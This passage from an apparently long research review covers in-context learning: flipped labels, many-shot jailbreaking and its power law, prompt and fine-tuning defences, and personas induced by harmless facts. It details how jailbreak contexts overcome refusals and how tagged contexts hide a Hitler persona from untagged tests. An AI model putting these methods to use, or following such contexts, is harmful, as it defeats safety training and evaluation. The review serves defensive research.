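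The order of examples seemed to matter more as worked solutions were added, the opposite of what happened in classification. Across five random orders, scores on the reasoning tasks varied more with many examples than with few. A second comparison supports this less clearly. An order with smooth transitions between topics nearly always did better than one with abrupt ones, but for GPT-5.2 on geometry its lead shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128, and for Qwen3-14B on number theory from 6.1 to 0.9.

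### Labels that contradict pretraining

In all these tasks, the examples agree with what the model learned in pretraining. A stricter test reverses the labels, so that positive movie reviews in the context are labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The usual meaning of the words then conflicts with the pattern in the examples. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether models, especially small ones, can follow the pattern.

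Early evidence suggested that the labels in examples have little effect on a model's answers. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving examples random labels barely lowered accuracy. For *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped every example's label in six two-label tasks, using 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would fall below 50 percent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, where a perfect reversal would have given 9.7 percent. GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and the smallest models barely changed.

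Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow flipped labels in the prompt. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31 percent accuracy on the true labels, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Not all instruction tuning has this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and still followed flipped labels.

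Doing worse with flipped labels does not show that a model cannot learn them, though later work has often drawn that conclusion about smaller models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task where the model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Examples in the context worked very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

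The strongest claim comes from Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, who tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. The formula for this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do that, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more informative. These are for movie reviews, scored against the true labels, in percent:

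| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

After eight examples, the base Llama model was giving the flipped label more often than the true one, even though the prompt also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment. Most of the other models were still shifting toward the flipped label when the test ended. Eight examples are too few to tell whether a model can't learn the flipped labels or just needs more examples.

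Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, adapted a test from Agarwal and colleagues in which models classify the sentiment of financial news. The examples rotate the three labels so that each sentiment has the wrong name. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B learned the rotated labels, but it needed many more examples than it did to start answering yes-or-no questions as a different persona would. Interpretations of the original test differ. Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to flip labels even with hundreds of examples, while Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. The Llama result favors Liu's reading.

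Small models can also learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested did so on tasks about understanding a given text, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The number of examples, the task and the model's post-training seem to matter at least as much as size. Post-training can also help models adapt when labels change meaning. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) swapped the definitions of labels in the prompt without changing their names. An instruction-tuned model kept 21 percent of its original score, while a model fine-tuned on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels (symbol tuning) kept 47 percent.

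Small models can very quickly abandon the usual meaning of words if the pattern is simple enough. Liu showed six base models, of up to 8 billion parameters, eight short descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 86 percent of the time when the examples had balanced labels, and never when all eight were labeled "cat". When the labels were a random mix of five nonsense words, the models gave the correct answer, "dog", a probability below 0.2 percent. Liu takes this as evidence against the view that a model infers the likely task from its examples. That conclusion seems too strong, because anyone who had read eight nonsense labels in a row would expect a ninth. But the experiment shows that changing which words a model uses is far easier than getting it to apply a reversed rule.

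### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

These experiments make more sense with a distinction from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task it is facing, and it then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a relation between inputs and labels that pretraining didn't teach it. Changing the labels separates the two, because each ability predicts different answers:

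| Labels in the examples | Recognition alone | Learning from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct answers | correct answers |
| Random | correct answers | answers near chance |
| Flipped | the usual answers | reversed answers |
| Invented, such as "foo" and "bar" | answers near chance | consistent use of the new labels |

The usual tests, with correct labels, can't separate task recognition from task learning. Random labels isolate recognition because they show the model what the inputs and possible answers look like, but not which answer goes with which input. In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, Pan and colleagues found that recognition alone gave fairly good results but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Learning improved with both, so it should account for more of the model's performance when the context holds hundreds of examples.

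Results with invented labels are similar. Wei and colleagues found that large models did almost as well with "foo" and "bar" as with real words, while small ones lost much more accuracy. Instruction tuning improved performance with invented labels, although it had made models worse at following flipped ones. It seems to have improved their ability to learn from examples but increased their reliance on the usual meaning of words even more. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also gives some evidence that recognizing a task and learning it from examples depend on different attention heads. Disabling the recognition heads stopped models from recognizing the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly made their answers less accurate.

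A model can override something from pretraining without learning a new task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs it had, models often answered two. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on pictures of this kind, but by only 2.9 points on pictures that matched expectations. The examples also shifted the model's attention from the parts of the image that identified the animal to those that showed its legs. But examples did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, which many models do poorly, so they seem to have brought out an existing ability rather than added a new one.

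Flipped labels are open to a similar objection. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to swap two labels, and pretraining text surely includes people saying the opposite of what they mean. With invented labels, the model has to learn new names, but often for categories it already knows. Tasks with an arbitrary rule give better evidence of learning. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of numbers that a linear formula had sorted into two classes, with labels that revealed nothing about the formula. Large enough models classified new lists better than chance, which they could not have done by recognizing a familiar category.

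A model can already produce most of the behaviors that post-training suppresses. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock usually has the knowledge to do so. Examples of an assistant complying would only have to bring out that ability, which may take far less evidence than teaching the model an arbitrary rule.

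## Many-shot jailbreaking and the power law behind it

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples it takes to overcome a trained refusal. The context contained a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by one new request. They named this method many-shot jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to act against its safety training.

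Most of the experiments tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, for three behaviors: helping with harmful requests, such as those about weapons or disinformation; answering yes-or-no questions about its personality as a psychopath might; and insulting users who had asked something ordinary. Five examples had no effect, while 256 produced these behaviors consistently. For harmful requests, the effect showed no sign of leveling off in contexts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

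Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, and found that about 128 examples were enough for every model. Such tests had only just become possible. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that context windows held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023.

### Starting difficulty and speed

Counting harmful replies is a crude way to follow this process. If a model refuses every time after 5 examples and again after 20, the count is zero in both cases, even if a harmful reply has become a thousand times more likely. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, averaged over many requests. It fell with the number of shots $n$ along a power law:

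$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ shots})\big] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

- $C$, the intercept, is the starting difficulty. With one example, $n^{-a}$ equals 1 and the whole expression equals $C + K$. The formula has no value at $n = 0$, but Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how unlikely the behavior is without examples.
- $a$, the exponent, is the speed at which examples wear the difficulty down. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the first term by $2^{-a}$, which is a cut of 29 percent if $a$ is 0.5 and 16 percent if it is 0.25.
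- $K$ is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If $K$ were 3, the typical probability of the harmful reply could never exceed $e^{-3}$, or 5 percent.

When $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is easy to work out how many shots bring the negative log-probability down to a level $L$:

$$C\,n^{-a} = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^{a} = \frac{C}{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/a}$$

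The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real model. They take $L = 1$ and 60 tokens per example.

| $C$ | $a$ | Shots needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 3,840 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 15,360 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 245,760 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 | 3.9 million |

With an exponent of 0.5, doubling $C$ quadruples the number of shots needed. But context windows have grown about 250-fold since early 2023, from 4,000 tokens to a million, and $C$ would have had to rise about sixteenfold to offset that growth. Halving the exponent raises the number of shots far more than doubling $C$ does, at least in this example. A high floor, $K$, would be better still. When $K$ is positive, the $L$ in the formula becomes $L - K$, and if $K$ is at least as large as $L$, no number of shots is enough.

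Larger models tended to have larger exponents. Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 family models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, and the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. One would expect this if the effect is ordinary in-context learning, which also tends to improve with size. The result is unwelcome because the models that could do the most harm would be the easiest to change in this way.

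### What training did to the two constants

Developers can use the law to judge a remedy. If training raises only $C$, the harmful behavior still appears, but in longer contexts. Training that lowers $a$ makes each additional example less effective.

Anil and colleagues first measured how ordinary post-training changed both constants. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each raised the intercept, so the harmful behavior became less likely at the start, but neither reduced the exponent. They then trained against the problem directly. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmless replies to contexts with up to ten harmful examples. In another, they gave a smaller version of Claude 2.0 such contexts during reinforcement learning and used a second model to penalize its harmful replies. The intercept rose again, but the exponent and the floor $K$ changed little. Anthropic wrote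 that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Supervised training eventually flattened the curve for harmless examples. Adding them to the context no longer made harmless replies more likely, because the model had already learned to give them. Training can evidently remove the effect of examples that agree with what the model learned from it, but it did not remove the effect of examples that contradict this.

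This test used short contexts, with at most ten shots in the training examples and up to 30 in the tests of the supervised models. The prediction that harmful behavior would still appear after several hundred shots extrapolates from the fitted line. Training on contexts with hundreds of shots might have had a different effect, and Anil and colleagues leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could work better.

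The exponent is also hard to interpret when replies are long. A paragraph has a large negative log-probability even if the model is certain to comply, because there are many ways to word it. Examples teach the model the style of the replies as well as the willingness to give them, and both lower that value. Some of the slope that remained after training may reflect style. Style can't explain the whole effect, though, because Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies more often as the examples accumulated, and a yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for style.

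### Why a remedy could be costly

Harmless tasks, including tests of trivia, logic and common sense, follow power laws of the same form. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as other in-context learning. They also show that such power laws can arise in a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict what followed it. If the mechanism is shared, weakening it to protect refusals will also make the model worse at learning from users' examples, and that learning is much of the reason developers offer a long context.

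A shared curve is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because several formulas fit these data about equally well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from the assumption that a model weighs hypotheses about its task. In the simplest case there are two hypotheses, that the assistant in this text complies and that it refuses. The model starts with prior probabilities $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ for them, and each example multiplies the odds of compliance by a factor $r$. The hypotheses are then equally likely after

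$$n = \frac{\ln(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{\ln r}$$

examples. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that $r$ is 1.1. If the odds against compliance start at a thousand to one, it takes 72 examples to make them even. If they start at a million to one, it takes 145. Under this formula, post-training that makes compliance a thousand times less likely costs an attacker only 73 more examples.

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but enough examples still raised the probability that the harmful task was the one at hand to nearly 1. This result resembles the earlier finding about intercepts and exponents. It also favors the view that examples select a behavior the model already has, since tuning seems to have left the behavior itself intact.

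The Bayesian law's fit alone does not establish any of this. Across seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163 and the power law 0.168, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues also suggest that the failure may occur because developers spend so much less computation on instruction tuning than on pretraining. In small models trained on artificial data, enough fine-tuning did suppress in-context learning of the unwanted behavior, and larger models needed more fine-tuning.

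### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also change the text before the model receives it, without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tried two such defenses on requests involving deception, with 205 harmful examples in the context. Placing examples of refusals at the beginning lowered the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. Placing a written warning both before and after the user's text lowered it from 61 to 2 percent.

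They did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, and they call for testing this before anyone relies on the warning. A model that reads a warning about manipulation with every long document may well start to treat harmless ones as manipulative. Anthropic said at the time that it had already put some mitigations in place and was still studying how changes to the prompt affect its models' usefulness.

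Placement in the context may explain much of the gap between the two defenses. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single example refusal to the context of Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the model gave harmful replies to 63.5 percent of requests. With the refusal at the start, the rate fell to 58.0 percent, a small improvement like the one for Claude 2.0. The rate was 42.5 percent with the refusal in the middle and 4.2 percent with it at the end, after the user's request.

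One refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful examples, which is hard to explain if every example counts equally. Recent text may carry more weight. Placing the refusal last could also work simply because the model's reply then comes directly after it and may continue in the same way.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects. On two sets of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent and from 8.0 to 8.4 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 19.3 to 19.7 percent on the first set and from 1.6 to 3.2 percent on the second. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than a point.

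### Later fine-tuning

Meta used fine-tuning again for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the training data included examples of safe behavior in contexts full of unsafe behavior, and this effectively neutralized longer attacks, even those with 256 shots.

Outside tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, including the one behind Chen and colleagues' 63.5 percent, are less encouraging. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested the same model on three sets of harmful requests with up to 48 examples, and between 21 and 46 percent of its replies were inappropriate. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, at least 96 percent of replies were inappropriate. Meta's result may hold for larger models or for the particular behaviors Meta trained against, and a defense against harmful instructions doesn't necessarily extend to insults.

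Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the model further on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot contexts that ended with an appropriate reply. Others were ordinary conversations or number sequences to continue, which they included to preserve in-context learning. Afterward, at least 96 percent of the model's replies were appropriate on each of the four sets.

Ackerman and Panickssery, unlike Anil and colleagues, found that training flattened the curves. For insults, the slope on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. They attribute the different result partly to the variety of conversation formats in their data. The number of examples in each training context seems at least as good an explanation. Their training contexts held 8 to 65 examples, which covers the whole range they tested, whereas the earlier supervised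 experiment trained on up to 10 examples and tested up to 30. Fine-tuning may flatten the curve up to the number of examples seen in training and have less effect beyond it.

One set of harmful requests kept a slope of −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery extend that line to estimate that harmful replies would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is well within the 128K tokens Llama 3.1 accepts, though they describe it as four times the model's window because they worked within 8,192 tokens.

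The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as before, scored about the same on a test of conversation, and refused fewer harmless requests. In long harmless conversations, however, two other language models acting as judges preferred the original's replies by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style and tendency to use lists that came from its original post-training. Flattening the curve evidently doesn't have to destroy in-context learning, at least in a small model and over a few dozen examples.

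Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a simpler measure, in which the company running the model removes from a user's text the markers that separate speakers' turns. This alone made at least 99 percent of the original model's replies appropriate in the tests with harmful requests, but more than half of its replies were still inappropriate in the tests with insults. They suspect that the measure worked so well partly because a small model has trouble following a dialogue without its usual markers. If so, it would protect larger models less.

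### Length apart from content

The explanation so far assumes that the examples weaken refusals, but context length alone might also weaken them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two effects by filling contexts of up to 128K tokens with different material. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests.

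Kim and colleagues found that context length predicted attack success better than the number of examples did. When they filled the same number of tokens with a few long harmful examples or with many short ones, the results followed much the same curve. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could be as effective as harmful examples. Success rose early, fell as the context grew, and rose again near the limit of the window, whereas the power law would suggest a steady rise.

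In the main experiments, each of these contexts also opened with an instruction meant to get the model to misbehave. When the instruction was a safe one, the models mostly resisted, although some weakened near the maximum length. The study therefore shows that long contexts make refusals less reliable when another part of the prompt already encourages misbehavior, but it is much weaker evidence that length alone has this effect.

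Meta had specifically trained Llama 3 to behave safely after harmful examples, which would make them look weak next to harmless examples that the training did not cover. Kim and colleagues' own test of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, before instruction tuning, fits this explanation. In that model, harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies, while harmless ones had little effect. Instruction tuning made the model less vulnerable to harmful examples and seems to have made it more vulnerable to harmless ones.

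Newer models mostly stay safe when only the length of the context changes. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a control for a different experiment, placing plainly stated harmful requests inside long texts and giving them to 15 models, most of them from 2025. All 15 handled every request safely when there was no surrounding text. With 64K tokens of surrounding text, they handled 95 percent of requests safely on average. Fourteen of the models stayed at 91 percent or above, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent. Fu and colleagues counted anything short of full assistance as safe, so some of the responses counted as safe may be partial failures.

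### Newer models under many-shot contexts

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much harder to jailbreak with many-shot contexts than Claude 2.0. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini many-shot contexts that ended in harmful requests. Fewer than 5 percent of the attempts succeeded, although neither model had been trained against this kind of attack. Rewording the requests raised the success rate to as much as 25 percent.

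More reasoning did not clearly help with these requests. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, so it was unclear whether an answer broke any rule. Their arithmetic tests avoid this ambiguity. The models had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked stretch of text, which contained many examples of wrong answers, such as 42 every time or seven times the correct result. The models copied the error more often when there were more examples, but for any given number of examples, the rate fell toward zero as the models did more reasoning.

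The decline was not always steady. When the examples gave answers seven times the correct result, a little reasoning made the error more common, probably because the model needed some reasoning to reproduce the pattern. Reasoning can thus help a model follow bad examples as well as recognize that it should ignore them.

Chen and colleagues report more recent figures for harmful requests. The last column gives the rate when the context ends with their single refusal.

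| Model | Examples in the context | Harmful replies | With one refusal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% | under 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% | under 2.5% |

The first two models answered about a tenth of the requests after only 32 examples. For the other two, the rate rose with the number of examples but stayed far below Claude 2.0's rate at 256. Developers have made progress, but we can't tell from these figures whether they raised the intercept or lowered the exponent. That would require the probability of a harmful reply at several lengths, which companies often don't disclose.

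All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The tests stopped at 256 examples, while a window of a million tokens has room for thousands. If later training mainly raised the intercept, the low rates at 256 examples would not last as more examples were added.

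## Harmless facts that change who the model says it is

The examples in many-shot jailbreaking are harmful, so a filter could in principle catch them. But a few harmless examples can also change a model's behavior if they all point to the same person.

In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with first-person answers about the life of Adolf Hitler. The answers cover details such as his birth in Austria near the German border, his favorite music and his daily habits. No single answer identifies the speaker, and none expresses a political or moral view.

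They then asked one of ten further questions, repeating each 20 times in separate conversations. Five were about the speaker's identity, such as name, birthplace and year of birth. The other five were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

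With about 6 facts in the context, half of the identity answers matched, and with 15 nearly all did. The alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 over the same range. Berczi and colleagues also give a figure of 20 to 30 percent for 32 facts and don't reconcile the two, so the size of the drop is less clear than when it happened.

These facts had changed the model's persona (the character it speaks as, normally the assistant). Six of them take up perhaps 200 tokens, so the length of the context can't have caused the change.

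The choice of questions makes the effect look larger than it is. Anyone answering as Hitler will almost by definition score badly when asked what they would do as ruler of the world. On a wider set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science, ethics, and AI and society, the average score fell only from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions, especially the ones about AI and society, have much the same answer whoever is speaking.

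### Which models and which personas

GPT-4.1 was more resistant. Its identity answers leveled off at about 90 percent, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B needed the most.

This ranking does not hold for every persona. In the *Terminator* films, the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the context placed the conversation in 1984, Llama gave the killer's answers about 30 percent of the time after 32 examples. GPT-4.1 did so 44 percent of the time after a single example and 70 to 79 percent of the time after more. With the year set to 1995, both models stayed below 10 percent.

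Three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples in the context. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a context can bring out a persona only if pretraining text represents that persona well, and that lists of cities or dishes don't point to anyone in particular.

That explanation fits the results for other historical figures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 characters, from Charles Darwin to a generic Victorian spiritualist. With 32 facts, the model took on the right identity in 50 percent of answers on average. The rate was 80 to 100 percent for the more famous characters and zero for some obscure ones.

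That explanation fits the bird names less well. Sturgeon and colleagues recount that earlier researchers fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, and it began to answer like someone living in the 1800s. So a model can adopt such a persona. Old bird names may just be weak evidence for it, since a modern assistant could easily list them too.

### A belief over personas

Nothing in a training text tells a language model for certain who is writing. To predict the next token well, the model has to work this out from the text itself, because a biography and a recipe continue differently. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this observation into a theory. They assume that every pretraining document comes from some hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and that the model has learned the distribution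 of documents exactly. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. For a finite list of concepts $c$, this is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid c)\,p(c)$, which is how likely the prompt is under concept $c$ times how common $c$ was to begin with. As examples accumulate, one concept usually ends up with nearly all the probability, and the model behaves as if it had selected that concept.

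Prompts don't look like pretraining documents. After stating that Albert Einstein was German, a biography goes on to his occupation, while a prompt made of examples jumps to Mahatma Gandhi's nationality. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example contains enough information to outweigh the misleading evidence from these jumps.

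In the paper's experiments, small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts became more accurate with more and longer examples, but in-context learning failed when the examples came from concepts that were not in the training data. If large models could only use concepts from their training data, a context could never teach them anything new. But models trained on just five concepts had little reason to learn a more general method, and large models can learn arbitrary rules for sorting lists of numbers from context. The theory suits personas better because pretraining text describes so many people.

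It also suggests why a few biographical facts affect answers about unrelated subjects. A single persona that accounts for all the facts is a far better explanation than an otherwise normal assistant with a separate quirk for each one, and a model that infers the persona also infers that person's other opinions. For example, if ten independent quirks each had a probability of one in a hundred, all ten together would have a probability of one in $10^{20}$. A persona that accounts for all ten would be far more likely, even with a prior probability of one in a million.

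### The formula and an example

Berczi and colleagues took their mathematical model from Bigelow and colleagues, who express a model's belief in a persona as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a hypothesis and that of its negation. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, and log-odds of −6 to about 0.25 percent. This scale is convenient because Bayes' rule becomes addition, with the evidence simply added to the prior log-odds. For a persona $c$ and a context $x$ with $N$ examples, their formula is

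$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o(c \mid x)}}$$

The prior log-odds are $b$, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The discount $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The remaining term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a vector with strength $m$ to the model's activations to push it toward the persona. Without steering, this term is zero.

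Suppose that the prior log-odds are −6. The table compares facts that each add exactly 1 with facts that count for less as they accumulate ($\alpha = 0.5$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that both versions reach 50 percent at 6 facts). The numbers are only an illustration.

| Facts | Log-odds, +1 per fact | Probability | Probability with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | 15% |
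| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | 72% |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 85% |
| 15 | 9 | 99.99% | 97% |

In the first version, every fact adds the same amount of evidence, but the first three raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points and the next three raise it by 45. Behavior can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change inside the model, and a test with two or three facts could find almost nothing wrong.

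Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions when the prompt included up to 128 examples of how someone with a given persona would answer. They used five personas, including a psychopath and a person who believes life has no meaning. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on data left out of the fitting, but they left out particular steering strengths rather than personas or context lengths. The result shows that the formula interpolates well, but it is weaker evidence that the formula could predict a model's behavior in contexts longer than any tested.

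Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state follows the same course. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes reading a belief over personas from the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. As statements by a psychopathic persona accumulated in the context, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 to 0.95. The researchers reported results from the layer where the persona stood out most, and choosing a layer this way makes a clear pattern easier to find.

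None of this proves that models carry out Bayesian inference, and Arora and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their law proves it. Their best evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted each law to the first 5 percent of a learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

### An S-curve and a power law

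Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives an S-shaped curve, while Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking with a power law. Much of the difference lies in what each curve plots. The power law describes the negative log-probability of a reply. If this equals $C n^{-a}$, the probability itself is

$$p = e^{-C n^{-a}}$$

With $C = 8$ and $a = 0.5$, the probability is 0.03 percent after one example, 14 percent after 16, 61 percent after 256 and 88 percent after 4,096. The probability also follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples.

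Bigelow and colleagues in fact derived their discount from a power law. They assumed that the loss on the $n$th example falls as $A n^{-\alpha}$, since a model that has read many examples finds the next one less surprising. If surprise measures evidence, the total from $N$ examples is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

which has the form of the last term in their formula.

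The two laws can't both be exact for the same behavior, because they differ once the behavior is common. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 110 times as many examples under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, but 1.7 times as many in the discounted version of the table. The laws may be hard to tell apart in real data because researchers usually average over many requests or personas. If each one switches abruptly but at a different point, the average climbs slowly. The 15 characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' study show this pattern. The average match was 25 percent with 10 facts, 47 percent with 20 and 50 percent with 32, although a few facts were enough for some characters and 32 were not enough for others.

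### Fine-tuning and context on one scale

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and context change the same belief, so that their effects add up:

$$\log O(\text{persona}) = b + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{context}}$$

If so, the right context should be able to undo fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts and then filled its context with an ordinary assistant's answers to personal questions. For example, when asked whether it wears glasses, the assistant answers that it has no physical form. The table shows how much of the lost alignment these answers restored.

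| Passes through the training data | Identity answers matching Hitler before the contrary answers | Lost alignment recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% |

Berczi and colleagues conclude that the persona hardens with training, until context no longer shifts it. The additive formula allows a simpler reading, in which the contrary answers lower the persona's log-odds by the same amount after two passes of training as after five. If the loss of alignment is proportional to the share of answers given as Hitler, recovering 68 percent of the loss after two passes would reduce that share from 71 to 23 percent. The log-odds would fall from 0.9 to −1.2, a drop of about 2.1. After five passes, the log-odds were 4.6. The same drop would leave them at 2.5, which corresponds to a share of 92 percent and a recovery of only 7 percent.

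The measured recovery was 14 percent, so the context seems to have shifted the belief at least as much after five passes as after two. The effect was less visible because the model started much further from 50 percent. This calculation is rough because it uses only two data points, and a log-odds value based on a rate of 99 percent is imprecise. If it holds, more contrary answers should also reverse the longer fine-tuning, which someone could test.

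In the models fine-tuned for one or two passes, the first 4 to 8 contrary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, which fits the formula badly. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it. This is plausible, and a Bayesian account can treat the format as evidence too, but the formula didn't predict the increase.

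A context can also tie a persona to a marker. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler, each enclosed in a pair of tags, with an equal number of untagged answers by a normal assistant. When the next question had the tags, nearly all of the model's answers about its identity matched Hitler. Without the tags, the model stayed close to its usual persona, so someone who tested it in this context with only untagged questions would probably miss the Hitler persona. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern.

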